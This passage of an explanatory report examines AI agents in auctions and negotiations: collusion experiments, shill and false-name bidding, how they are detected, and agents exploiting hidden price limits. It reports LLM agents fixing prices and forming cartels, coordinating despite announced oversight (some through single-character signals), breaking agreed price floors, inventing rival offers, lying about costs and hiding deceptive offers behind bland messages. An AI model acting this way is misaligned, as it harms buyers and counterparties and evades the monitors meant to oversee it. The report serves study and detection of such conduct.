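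The agents also responded only mildly to each other. When a rival cut its price by 10 cents, an agent with the profit-focused instruction cut its own by about 1 cent in the next round on average, and an agent with the other instruction by about 0.2 cents. Punishment that weak seems unlikely to deter undercutting. Fish and colleagues also told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should weaken any collusion that rests on fear of future retaliation, but the average price barely moved, from $1.689 to $1.685. Some of the agents may have settled on a profitable price without working out how much they could gain by undercutting. Buyers pay too much whether agents collude or make this mistake, but a principal has a reason to replace an agent that makes the mistake. When Fish and colleagues paired agents with different instructions, the agent that charged less earned more.

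They also tested bidding in 24 runs of a first-price auction between two GPT-4 agents with the same limit, *v*. If both bidders know they have the same limit, competition drives their bids up to *v*. Agents reminded that higher bids win more often bid almost their full limits and earned 0.006*v* each per round. Agents reminded that lower bids mean lower payments earned 0.115*v* each, so the seller received about 77% of *v*.

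That figure is hard to interpret when limits are hidden. Each agent received its own limit and, as the set-up is described, wasn't told that its rival's was the same. An honest bidder in that position bids below its limit, and in the textbook case with two bidders it bids only half. Over 300 rounds the agents could have learned that their rival was bidding close to them, so low bids are more suspicious in later rounds. But a provider that saw only one round at 77% of *v* would have no reason to suspect collusion.

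### Signals in the bids themselves

The last digits of a bid hardly affect the price, so bidders can use them to send messages, a practice economists call code bidding. The best-known case comes from American spectrum auctions in the 1990s. U.S. West was competing with McLeod for licence number 378, in Rochester, Minnesota, when it bid $313,378 for a licence in Iowa that McLeod had expected to win. McLeod then stopped competing for Rochester.

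Agents can also signal through a pattern of small moves. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) describes a seller that lowers its asking price by one cent in a stalled market to show others that it wants to cooperate. An agent that bids for GPU-hours in fractions of a cent would have even more small price changes to use as signals. An honest agent testing the market could make the same moves, so they are convincing evidence of collusion only if rivals respond consistently.

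Das, Sarkar and Jadhav (2026), in *Analysis of Supply Information, Code Bidding, and Efficiency*, argue that traders use tacit signals in e-NAM, India's online market for farm produce. Only approved traders can bid, and they can see how many bidders are present and how much produce arrived and sold in recent days. Each lot attracts between one and seven bids. These conditions favour coordination, and Das and colleagues report price patterns consistent with it. The evidence is indirect because the market does not publish losing bids or the order in which bids arrived, where a code would appear. It also comes from a market in which the traders may well all be human.

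Agents can also divide a market so that they rarely bid against each other. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha et al., 2024) simulated firms that chose how much of several goods to sell, and found that language models came to dominate different goods without being told to collude. On a compute market, one agent might take the H100 chips and another the B200s, and each could claim that its training jobs run better on that type.

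### Sellers that can send messages

Agrawal and colleagues tested what happens when language-model sellers can talk to each other. Five sellers and five buyers traded an unnamed metal in a double auction for 30 rounds. Each lot cost every seller $80 and was worth $100 to every buyer. Each agent could trade one lot per round, and matched pairs traded at the average of the bid and the asking price. In the main comparisons, all the agents ran on GPT-4.1. The agents kept notes between rounds, and each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers. The prompt did not suggest what to write, though Agrawal and colleagues expected capable models to treat the channel itself as a nudge to collude.

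The sellers could send messages in ten sessions but not in another ten. In other sessions, they learned that an overseer was reading their messages and that they would lose their trading licences if they colluded. If the overseer gave the messages its highest collusion score, it permanently limited the sellers' messages to five characters. In the sessions with profit pressure, the chief executive told each seller in a note that management was tracking its average trade price and would decommission it if its margins were poor.

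| Condition | Average trade price (95% interval) | Sellers' total profit (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Messages allowed | $90.52 (88.06 to 92.87) | $451 (381 to 521) |
| No messages | $87.71 (86.18 to 89.69) | $613 (385 to 919) |
| Messages, with announced oversight | $86.24 (85.15 to 87.30) | $365 (258 to 481) |
| Messages, with profit pressure | $96.26 (95.84 to 96.60) | $378 (200 to 593) |
| Messages, with both | $96.16 (95.65 to 96.55) | $450 (326 to 579) |

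Agrawal and colleagues treat $90, the midpoint between the two limits, as the competitive price. But with five sellers at $80 and five buyers at $100, any price in between would let all ten trade. A price above $90 shows that sellers got more than half of the gain, which could result from hard bargaining as well as collusion. The intervals with and without messages also overlap, so trade prices alone are weak evidence that talking helped the sellers.

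The other evidence is stronger. Sellers with messaging asked for more than $90 on average, and their asking prices moved closer together over the session. Another language model, scoring their private reasoning from 1 to 4, also rated it as containing more plans to coordinate. Its scores were very similar when it judged the same material ten times, but no human graders checked whether they were accurate.

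The sellers who could talk earned less in total, although these intervals overlap too. Dividing profit by margin suggests that sellers made roughly 43 of 150 possible trades with messages and 79 without. Trading every round at $90 would have earned them $1,500, more than three times what they made with messages. Their coordination mostly led to a stand-off, with sellers holding out and buyers refusing to pay. Such a cartel harms buyers without enriching its members, so an investigator who looks only for unusual profits would miss it.

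Announced oversight lowered the price, and the intervals do not overlap with those for unsupervised messages. The price was close to the one without any messages, so it is hard to tell whether the sellers were avoiding punishment or had lost their means of coordinating. Some kept trying to coordinate with single characters such as a downward arrow.

Profit pressure raised the price much more, and adding oversight did not reduce it. However, the note rewarded a high average price rather than a high total profit. A seller could satisfy it alone by refusing low-priced trades, and Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the sellers may have done this without colluding. If a principal scores an agent on its price per trade, the agent may hold out for high prices and lose most of its trades.

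The choice of model mattered less than the pressure. GPT-4.1 sellers averaged $91.44 (89.57 to 93.22), Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers $88.63 (86.33 to 90.97) and a mixed group $89.37 (87.82 to 90.97).

### Auctions with private limits

Every seller in that experiment had the same cost. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on an online forum, comes closer to a market with hidden limits. It describes auctions with three buyers and three sellers, who had different private limits and could message anyone over eight rounds. Their only stated goal was to maximise profit.

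Models from every major developer used the messages to fix prices. The share of games in which a model scored at least 7 out of 10 for illegality ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4, with o3 at 51% and Claude Opus 4 at 36%.

In their messages, the agents coordinated much as human rings do. One seller told its rivals that its cost was $42 and proposed coordinating prices. Others took turns offering the lower price. One seller would ask $70 and its partner $71, and they would swap places in the next round. Taking turns lets a ring share its gains without payments between members. Sellers also told each other what they knew about a buyer's bids, so hiding a limit protects a trader less when those on the other side share information.

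When the experimenters blocked messages between sellers, some sellers made private deals with buyers instead. A seller would ask $40, a buyer would bid $64, and they would trade at the midpoint, $52. The auction matched the lowest asking prices with the highest bids, so the pair jumped ahead of their rivals. Both gained at the expense of the buyers and sellers they displaced. A monitor that checks only for coordination among sellers or among buyers would miss these deals.

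The percentages are less reliable than the examples. o3 assigned the scores and was also one of the models tested, and the post doesn't report any human checks or how much prices rose. A message that proposes a price floor can earn a high score even if the other agents ignore it. The prompt also told each agent that it was only an execution algorithm and that another system handled risk checks, which may have suggested that the agent wasn't responsible for legal compliance.

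### Price agreements in Vending-Bench Arena

In Vending-Bench, a simulation created by the AI testing company Andon Labs, a language model runs a vending-machine business for a year. In the Arena version, several models run competing machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other. The models set prices rather than bid, but the results are more recent than most of the auction experiments because Andon Labs has kept testing new models.

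Newer models do not necessarily collude less. Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel in an early round. According to the website Claude World, it recruited all three competitors and agreed on $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, though TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* mentions only a deal with one rival over bottled water. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the later Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than its predecessors had. But the newer Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, which also counts cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

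In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 competed in a simulated vending business. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, according to Reece (2026), citing a TechCrunch report. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. This gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin and could draw customers from any rival that kept to the agreement. Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives $11,182 for Opus 5, but according to TechFeed, that figure is the model's average over five solo runs.

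Sol's price cut is the kind of cheating that a ring has to deter. It was easy to see because the rivals could compare Sol's price with the agreed floor. A bidder with a hidden limit could have claimed that its limit had risen. The Arena is also a contest that ranks models by their final balance, which encourages them to treat any profitable move as fair. Some of the published accounts describe a single round.

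### From simulations to compute markets

These experiments had between two and ten agents. That may be realistic for one type of chip in one region, but the results are weak evidence about a market with hundreds of bidders, where a ring would have to recruit far more members. A bigger problem is that only the forum experiment gave agents different private limits, and it measured what they wrote rather than what they gained. Fish and colleagues gave both bidders the same limit, Agrawal and colleagues gave all sellers the same cost, and the July vending-machine operators all paid $1.50 a bottle. So it is unclear how much hidden limits hinder collusion between language models. Economic theory suggests that they make it harder, but they may be only a minor obstacle for agents that tell each other their limits within a few rounds.

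Evidence from deployed systems mostly concerns retail prices. Fish and colleagues cite field studies of pricing software at German petrol stations and in online retail, and report that several airlines and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace have begun to use generative AI for pricing. They also cite Adams and colleagues (2026), who found that markups grew faster at firms that had adopted AI pricing. Collusion could explain that growth, but so could software that better estimates what each customer is willing to pay.

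## How do fake bidders work, and how are they detected?

In the earlier second-price auction, agents A, B and C have limits of $3.00, $2.80 and $2.10. If the provider places a shill bid of $2.95 under another name, A pays $2.95 instead of $2.80. How much the provider earns depends on how high it sets the shill bid.

| Provider's shill bid | Winner | Provider receives |
|---|---|---|
| None, or below $2.80 | A | $2.80 |
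| $2.95 | A | $2.95 |
| $2.99 | A | $2.99 |
| $3.05 | The provider's own account | Nothing, and the hour is unsold |

The best shill bid is just below A's limit, which the provider normally doesn't know. Suppose the provider can see that B's bid has set the price at $2.80, but knows only that A's limit is equally likely to lie anywhere between $2.80 and $3.80. An unsold hour is worth $1.00 to the provider. A shill bid of $2.95 then has an 85% chance of earning an extra 15 cents and a 15% chance of losing $1.80, for an average loss of about 14 cents. Any other shill bid above $2.80 would also lose money on average. But if the provider knows that A's limit is $3.00, it can bid $2.99 and gain 19 cents without risk. It also risks little if it can go back to B after a failed attempt and sell the hour for $2.80.

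Sellers on eBay have found a way to discover a bidder's hidden limit during the auction by using fake bids, known as shill bids. An eBay bidder enters a maximum, and the site's software bids for them up to that amount. The software normally answers a new bid by going one increment higher, but it never exceeds the leader's maximum. *Shill Bidder's Behavior in a Second-Price Online Auction* (Herzog, 2014) describes how the "Discover-and-Stop" strategy exploits this rule. If the increment is 2 cents and the leader's maximum is $3.00, a shill bid of $2.90 moves the price to $2.92. A shill bid of $2.99 moves it to $3.00 instead of $3.01, so the seller can tell that the price has reached the leader's maximum and knows to stop.

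Engelberg and Williams tried shill bidding in 2009 with 30 pairs of baseball tickets. The tickets they sold averaged $76.65, against $73.79 for similar tickets without shill bids, but they accidentally bought back 7 of the 30 pairs. For a seller of GPU-hours with the same results, seven unsold hours would cost several times more than the 4% gain on the other 23, unless the seller could quickly resell them at nearly the same price.

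### Why a shill bid differs from a reserve price

If the provider chose its $2.95 bid before seeing any others, the bid would have the same effect on this sale as a secret reserve price of $2.95. Komo, Kominers and Roughgarden (2024), in *Shill-Proof Auctions*, explain that the two differ because a seller sets a reserve in advance but can place a shill bid after watching the competition.

Learning more about bidders' limits does not always make shill bidding profitable for the seller. Komo and colleagues consider an ascending auction in which limits are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution, and the seller has already set the most profitable opening price. As the price rises, the seller learns only that the remaining bidders would pay at least the current amount, which gives it no reason to shill. A seller that knew the actual limits would sometimes use shill bids to push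 the price to just below the highest one. In some other formats, such as an auction in which the price falls until somebody accepts it, shilling would not be profitable even with this knowledge.

Shill bidding also lets the seller keep the opening price low. If the provider published a reserve of $2.95, B and C would have no reason to take part, and a buyer with an uncertain limit might lose interest. A low opening price attracts early bids, and the seller can raise the price later with shill bids. Starting low can also reduce the seller's fees, because some auction sites charge more for a higher opening price.

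### Buyers who bid under several names

Buyers can also use fake identities, but they do it to lower the price. A fake identity doesn't help a buyer in a second-price auction for one item, because an extra bid can only raise the price or leave it unchanged. It can help when several items are on sale and bidders can bid on combinations.

The standard extension of the second-price auction to this case is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction. It accepts the combination of bids with the highest total value and charges each winner the value that the other bidders lose because it takes part. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) shows how a buyer can exploit this rule.

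Their numbers also apply to two GPUs rented for the same hour. One buyer values each GPU at $7, or $14 for both. Its rival values the pair at $12 but has no use for a single GPU. If the buyer bids under one name, it wins both and pays $12, the value its rival loses. If it bids $7 for one GPU under each of two names, it also wins both. The auction treats the second name as another bidder that gains $7, so the first name pays $12 − $7 = $5. The second name pays $5 for the same reason, so the buyer pays $10 in total and saves $2.

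Yokoo and colleagues prove that no auction for combinations of items can always allocate the items where they are worth most and also prevent buyers from ever gaining by bidding under false names. They also note that using a false name is easier than colluding, because an email address is cheap and the buyer needs no partner.

A buyer that splits its bid without knowing its rivals' demands can end up paying more. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz, 2019) gives an example in which a buyer needs two items and values them at 0.5 each. If its rival also needs two and values them at 0.4 each, splitting the bid cuts the buyer's payment from 0.8 to 0.6. If the rival wants only one item and values it at 0.4, splitting raises the payment from 0.4 to 0.8. With these values, splitting lowers the buyer's average payment only if the rival is more than twice as likely to want two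 items as one.

Gafni and colleagues also prove that when two bidders compete for two identical items, bidding honestly under one name is an equilibrium if each bidder has at least a two-thirds chance of wanting only one item. This holds for any distribution of values per item. With three or more bidders, no such threshold works for every distribution.

Bidding under false names is also unprofitable in a VCG auction for identical items if every bidder values each extra unit less than the last, as *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* explains. A buyer with many small, separate jobs may value GPUs this way, but a buyer whose training run needs eight GPUs at once does not, because the first seven are worthless without the eighth. Compute auctions that let buyers bid for whole blocks are therefore more exposed to false-name bidding than auctions for single GPU-hours.

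### One dataset under several names

A data seller can use extra names to sell a buyer the same data twice. Suppose a buyer's agent values a collection of street photographs at $2.80 and a second copy at nothing. The seller lists the collection under two names, with different descriptions, at $2.10 each. If the agent buys both, it pays $4.20 for data it values at $2.80. Listings under several names at similar prices can also look like competition, so an agent that compares offers may mistake the seller's price for the market price.

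A supplier can also profit from extra names if a marketplace divides revenue equally among its suppliers. If three suppliers share $90, each gets $30. If one of them lists its data again under a fourth name, each name gets $22.50 and that supplier collects $45.

A marketplace that holds the files can find exact copies by computing a short code from each file and comparing the codes. Altering a single record changes the code, so the marketplace also has to search for near-matches between records. A buyer that sees only samples can miss copies, because two samples from different parts of the same dataset may have nothing in common. Two honest sellers may also have collected the same public web pages, so overlap doesn't prove duplication.

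### What a shill bidder's record looks like

Because a single shill bid looks like an honest one, most detection methods examine a bidder's behaviour over time. *Detecting Multiple Seller Collusive Shill Bidding* (Trevathan, Aitkenhead and colleagues, 2018) lists six features of an aggressive shill in an ascending online auction, though an honest bidder can have every one of them.

| Feature | Why a shill might do this | Why an honest bidder might |
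|---|---|---|
| Bids mostly in one seller's auctions | It works for that seller | It trusts the seller, or nobody else has the item |
| Bids often | Each bid can raise the price | It raises its bid in steps instead of entering a maximum |
| Rarely wins | Winning leaves the item unsold | It has a low limit |
| Responds quickly to rivals | Rivals get more time to bid again | It is watching the auction closely |
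| Raises the price by small amounts | A big jump could drive rivals away | It wants to pay as little as possible |
| Bids early and then stops | A late bid might win by accident | The price has passed its limit |

Trevathan and colleagues illustrate these features with an invented auction in which a shill places 7 of the 15 bids, each $1 above the last honest bid. The winner pays $33 but could have won with $21 if there had been no shill.

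Their Shill Score rates each of the six features between 0 and 1, takes the weighted average and multiplies it by 10. With equal weights, for example, ratings of 0.9, 0.5, 1, 0.9, 1 and 0.8 give a score of 8.5. In any auction a bidder wins, every rating except the one for wins drops to zero, because a shill is trying to lose.

A seller can lower the score by spreading its bids across several shill accounts. If two shills take turns within an auction, each places fewer bids, and if they take turns between auctions, each appears less often with that seller. In a case that reached an American court in 2001, three men had used more than 40 eBay accounts to bid in hundreds of art auctions. Trevathan and colleagues point out that misdescribed items and unrealistically high bids exposed the men, so a more careful group might have escaped detection.

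### Links between accounts

An operator can check whether accounts share an internet address, but honest people also share computers and networks, and a fake bidder can change its address by reconnecting. Trevathan and colleagues also warn against relying on customer feedback, because new honest users have none and a dishonest seller can build up good ratings by selling cheap items to their own accounts.

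Seller accounts can also be linked through the bidders they share. In one example from Trevathan and colleagues, a bidder has taken part in 40 auctions by one seller, 30 by another, and only 3 and 2 by two more. Their algorithm connects all the sellers that share a bidder, then keeps the first two as suspects because they account for most of the bidder's activity. It recalculates the bidder's score for each suspect without the rating for loyalty to one seller, since a seller with two accounts can lower that rating by splitting auctions between them. If the bidder behaves like a shill towards both sellers, the algorithm raises its original score. Trevathan and colleagues tested this only on simulated auctions, and their version assumes that the linked sellers share a single shill account.

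### Prices that don't fit the number of bids

Another approach is to look for unusual auctions instead of unusual bidders. In *Statistical Properties of Online Auctions*, Namazi and Schadschneider studied 173,315 auctions of new products from one day in March 2004 and 52,373 auctions of websites and domain names over ten months, all on eBay Germany. In both sets, the average final price was roughly proportional to the number of bids raised to a power slightly above 1.5, so auctions with twice as many bids had average prices nearly three times as high. They treated an auction as suspicious if its price was more than one standard deviation from the price predicted from its number of bids, measured on a logarithmic scale.

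Eight of nine auctions that users had exposed as manipulated fell outside this range. Namazi and Schadschneider also investigated ten random auctions outside it and found clear signs of shill bidding in seven. These results are encouraging, but a range of one standard deviation would leave out about a third of auctions even if nobody cheated. Namazi and Schadschneider also did not report a similar check of auctions inside the range, so these signs may be common there too. On a compute market, the normal relation between price and bid count would depend heavily on the bidding software, because one agent might enter its limit once while another raises its bid a cent at a time.

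### How common are shill bidders?

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *How Serious is Shill Bidding in Online Auctions?*, classified 8.85% of bidders on eBay Motors as shills, which Komo and colleagues cite as nearly 10%. These bidders took part in 22.2% of the listings.

Chen and colleagues used nine months of Toyota listings from 2008 and 2009. eBay had hidden most of each bidder's name, so they first had to work out which bids came from the same person, using the visible characters, the bidder's rating and its behaviour. This method correctly identified 81% of bidders whose full names were visible. They then measured the six features above, plus how long before the auction's end each bidder stopped bidding, and condensed the seven measures into three scores. A statistical model sorted bidders into four groups on each score. They counted a bidder as a shill if it fell into the most suspicious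 group on at least two of the three scores.

Chen and colleagues had no confirmed shills to check the result against, so the 8.85% is the share of bidders that matched their description of a shill. It also depends on the number of groups. For one of the scores, one statistical criterion favoured eight or more groups and another favoured a single group, so they chose four to match the other two scores.

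No bidder was in the most suspicious group for both quick, early bidding and small increments. Anyone who qualified on two scores therefore qualified on one of these and a third score, which mostly reflects how rarely a bidder wins. The estimate could therefore wrongly include honest people who repeatedly look for a bargain and fail to get one.

Chen and colleagues estimate that shill bidding raised a car's selling price by 5.5% of its value in a standard price guide, or $550 for a car with a guide value of $10,000. Listings suspected of shill bidding opened at 13% of guide value on average, compared with 47% for other listings, which fits the theory that sellers who use shills start low. But a low opening price also leaves more room for early bids in small steps, which the detection method treats as suspicious, so some of this difference may come from the method.

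### A test against known shills

Herzog could use confirmed cases because a security flaw at ricardo.ch, a Swiss auction site, sent users' names, addresses and telephone numbers to every visitor's browser. He collected these details from December 2013 to April 2014 and counted a bid as a shill bid if the bidder and the seller shared a telephone number or appeared to live in the same household. He found such bids in 5,799 auctions, or 0.34% of the total. The true share must be higher, because his method misses sellers who ask friends at other addresses to bid for them.

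Many of these shills did not behave as the literature expected. About a quarter of their 8,789 bids fitted none of the known strategies, even after Herzog loosened the definitions. Chen and colleagues describe a field experiment in which Grether, Porter and Shum identified seven bidders in Texas who were very likely shills by changing the minimum bid increment at a used-car auction site. These bidders usually raised the price by large amounts, whereas the Shill Score looks for small raises.

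Herzog then tested the Shill Score on 1,285 sellers known to have used shills. This should have made the task easier, because he could be almost certain that their other bidders were honest. Flagging the highest-scoring bidder for each seller caught 215 shills (15.1% of them) and falsely accused 1,040 honest bidders (1.8%), so only about 17% of the flags were right. Shills made up about 2.4% of the seller-bidder pairs he examined, which means the score was about seven times better than picking at random, but much too weak to justify punishing anyone.

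He also fitted a statistical model to the confirmed cases, using features such as the share of auctions a bidder had lost and how often it had bid in the same seller's auctions. The model reliably identified shills in a narrow sample of event-ticket auctions with one kind of shill bidding. Across all categories, it flagged more honest bidders than shills, and some features that suggested shilling in one sample suggested honest bidding in another.

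More complex classifiers still need confirmed cases. Trevathan and colleagues describe a neural network trained on labels from another detection method, so it could learn only to reproduce that method's judgements. In four classifier studies that Chen and colleagues list, the share of shills ranged from 5% to 26%, which suggests that the researchers defined shills quite differently.

An auction company has better evidence because it knows who registered each account, but it may have little reason to use it. Ricardo.ch, for example, earned more when prices rose. Its rules called for a ban after a second offence, and 45% of the buyer accounts with confirmed shill bids were used to shill in more than one auction. By the end of Herzog's study, only 10% of all the buyer accounts with confirmed shill bids had been suspended or closed.

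### How many accusations would be right?

Even a much better detector would produce many false accusations if shills were rare. Suppose it catches 90% of shills and wrongly flags 5% of honest bidders. In a market with 10,000 bidders, the results depend on how many are shills.

| | 10% are shills | 1% are shills |
|---|---|---|
| Shills in the market | 1,000 | 100 |
| Shills flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Honest bidders flagged | 450 | 495 |
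| Share of flags that are right | 67% | 15% |

The first column is close to Chen and colleagues' estimate. If the true figure is 1%, more than five out of six of the same detector's flags are wrong. Its false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1% for 90% of its flags to be right.

A second test can help if its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's. With the same error rates, it would flag 81 of the 90 shills and about 25 of the 495 honest bidders that the first test flagged, so about 77% of the remaining flags would be correct. Two scores based on the same bidding history are likely to make related mistakes, because an honest bidder with an unusual habit is likely to fail both. Payment records or account ownership would make a better second test.

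### Which signs would AI bidders leave?

The signs that depend on timing and effort are the least likely to work for trading agents. An honest agent can respond to every bid within a second and raise its offer by a cent each time, because bidding takes it almost no effort. A shill agent has less reason to bid early, since its rivals don't need hours to notice a new price. And if each agent submits one sealed bid per round, there are no response times to measure.

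A shill has to lose, and it has to bid in the auctions of the seller it serves. These two signs should also expose shills run by software, as long as the account has a history. But unless the market checks who is behind each agent, software can open a new account for every auction. Each account would then have one lost auction, like many honest newcomers. An investigator would instead have to check how often the runner-up in the seller's auctions was a new account that never returned.

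A very small gap between the two highest bids may also indicate a shill, because a shill that knows the winner's limit will bid just below it. If three honest bidders' limits are each equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and $4.00, the top two will be within a cent of each other in fewer than 1% of second-price auctions. A seller whose auctions regularly end with gaps that small probably knows its customers' limits. The market operator would have to make this comparison, because the winner's full bid is normally secret. It would also have to check whether the agents all take their limits from the same posted rental rate, since honest bids would then often be within a cent of each other too.

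## How can an agent exploit limits that others keep hidden?

Suppose a buyer's agent that can pay at most $3.00 for a GPU-hour negotiates with a seller's agent that can accept no less than $2.00. Any price in between benefits both principals, who have $1.00 of gain to divide. Either agent can capture nearly all of that gain if it learns the other's limit, without needing a partner or a second account. The buyer's agent can make a final offer of $2.01 and keep 99 cents, or the seller's agent can hold out for $2.99.

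An agent that doesn't know the other side's limit has to guess. Suppose a buyer's agent can pay up to $3.00 and knows only that the seller's limit is equally likely to be anywhere between $1.60 and $2.60. Its best take-it-or-leave-it offer is $2.30, which the seller accepts 70% of the time, so the buyer gains 49 cents on average and the seller about 25 cents. If the seller's limit leaked every time and the agent offered one cent more than that limit, the buyer would gain 89 cents on average and the seller 1 cent. The total gain would rise because no deals would fail, but nearly all of it would go to the buyer.

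### How limits leak in a negotiation

The simplest way to learn a limit is to ask. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) tests agents' loyalty to their principals. In one scenario, a seller's agent is asking $15,000 for a used Honda and must not reveal that its principal would take $12,000. The simulated buyer starts by asking for the lowest price the agent would accept.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain with one another over cars, electronics and houses. The researchers told each buyer's agent not to reveal its budget unless necessary, but many revealed it when the seller asked early on. The sellers then moved their offers towards that figure, even when it was above the retail price, and some buyers accepted. Buyers overpaid most often when their budget was 20% above retail. The newer models in the test, such as o3 and GPT-4.1,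 did not overpay, and all nine models are now old.

An agent can also reveal its limit without stating it. If a buyer's agent offers $2.50, $2.75 and then $2.88, each raise is about half the last, and a seller can work out that the offers are approaching $3.00. An agent reveals its limit even faster if it honestly answers hypothetical questions. If a seller's limit is between $1.60 and $2.60, a buyer can find it to the cent with seven questions like "would you take $2.10?", because each answer halves the range. A software agent may answer all seven, though a person would probably lose patience first.

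A direct leak is fairly easy to find in a log. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) counts a disclosure when the limit appears in a sentence about limits or authority and does not merely repeat the other side's current offer. This rule would miss the pattern of offers described above. Probing and honest comparison shopping both leave a series of questions or small offers that never lead to a purchase.

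Some agents break their own limits. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, buyers exceeded their budgets in 0.4% (GPT-4o-mini) to 11.8% (Qwen2.5-7B) of cases, and sellers sold below cost in 0.3% to 7.9%. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model, also tried to accept offers that would have lost it money, although it knew its own value or cost. An investigator who sees a seller whose minimum is $2.00 accept $1.90 may therefore be seeing simple incompetence.

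### Do agents use what they know?

Language models have been surprisingly bad at exploiting an opponent's limit when they know it. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), pairs of agents running on the same model bargained over groceries such as rice and soap for up to six rounds. In each round, both agents sent a message and a price, and they traded at the midpoint once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's. In some trials, one agent knew both limits, while the other knew only its own and the range containing its opponent's.

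Theory predicts that the informed side will take most of the gain. With all five models it got less than half.

| Model | Share of the gain kept by an informed seller | Share kept by an informed buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 35% |

Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain that the uninformed agents made ambitious opening offers and the informed agents conceded towards them. This looks more like a flaw in the models than a protection that principals can rely on. When they trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own profit, an informed buyer moved the price in its favour by about 45% of the available gain, or 45 cents in the GPU example. One trained seller pushed the average price above the untrained buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money by trading.

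Training also made the agents less honest, according to a language-model judge that rated their claims about their limits from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against their own interest). The untrained informed agents already averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 means misleading but technically true. The trained buyer's score fell by 0.35 and the trained sellers' by up to 0.72. Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that a routine language-model judge can detect such deception, but their judge saw both agents' true limits, which a market monitor usually can't see.

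An agent's messages may not show the problem. In a trial with a model that researchers had trained as both buyer and seller, the model's messages were nearly the same bland pleasantries as before, but its price offers went past the other side's limit.

### False claims about costs and rival offers

An agent that cannot learn the other side's limit can misstate its own. In one negotiation from *Who Should Know What?*, a GPT-5.1 buyer made three offers to a Claude Sonnet 5 seller, all above the seller's cost of 22.4. The seller made a false claim about its cost, and the buyer repeated that claim in its reasoning for a later offer.

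A false rival offer works in a similar way. If the provider's agent says that another buyer has offered $2.80 for the GPU-hour, a buyer that believes the claim will pay at least $2.80, even though the provider would have accepted $2.00. The lie has the effect of a shill bid but leaves no bid on record. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports that some models, most often o4-mini, invented claims about their alternatives. *EvoEmo* (2025) found manipulative tactics in seller agents after a selection process that rewarded higher prices, and its example of a lie that such a goal rewards is a fictitious "another interested buyer".

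An investigator with access to the agent's instructions can compare them with what it told the other side. A claim to have a rival offer is the easiest to check because the investigator can look for the offer in the agent's records, though the agent may have received it through a channel the investigator can't see. A claim about a limit is harder to judge because the principal may have changed the limit during the talks, or the agent may have described its target price as its minimum. Human negotiators commonly bluff about how low they will go, so a market would have to decide whether to treat the same bluff by an agent as misconduct.

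### Stronger models get better prices

A seller that repeatedly gets higher prices than its competitors may know its customers' limits, or it may just have a better agent.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured this difference with real goods. Sixty-nine employees told Claude in December 2025 what they wanted to sell and buy, and each received a $100 budget. Agents then posted offers and haggled in a workplace chat channel without consulting the employees they represented. They agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods.

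Anthropic ran the market four times at once, and only one run determined which goods actually changed hands. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Across the runs, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller (*p* = 0.030), and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer (*p* = 0.015). These differences are large given the median price of $12. The same owner's broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 with an Opus seller and $38 with a Haiku seller. The estimates come only from completed deals, and Anthropic notes that they may overstate the effect if Opus agents also found better opportunities.

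The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice. On a seven-point fairness scale with 4 in the middle, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, and Opus users rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 11 preferred the results of the Haiku run. Complaints from principals are therefore probably a poor way to find exploitation.

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave that instruction. An investigator should therefore give little weight to a prompt that tells an agent to "negotiate hard".

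One agent publicly announced that it had "up to $100" for a bicycle. The seller's agent asked for $75, and they settled on $65. This is weak evidence that disclosure is harmless, because everyone had received the same budget and few people would pay $100 for a broken bicycle.

The cost of using a weaker agent may depend on whether it is buying or selling. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, weaker buyers paid DeepSeek-R1 sellers 1% to 2% more than a DeepSeek-R1 buyer paid, while weaker sellers earned 7% to 14% less from a DeepSeek-R1 buyer.

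A seller may not need to know a buyer's limit if the buyer's agent barely compares offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) describes a simulated market from Microsoft in which agents for customers deal with agents for competing businesses. The models favoured the first proposal they received so strongly that responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality. In a compute market, a provider could exploit this by answering first with a high price. Its record would show fast replies and many sales at above-average prices, but a provider that offers good service to customers in a hurry could have the same record.

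### The operator's hidden reserve price

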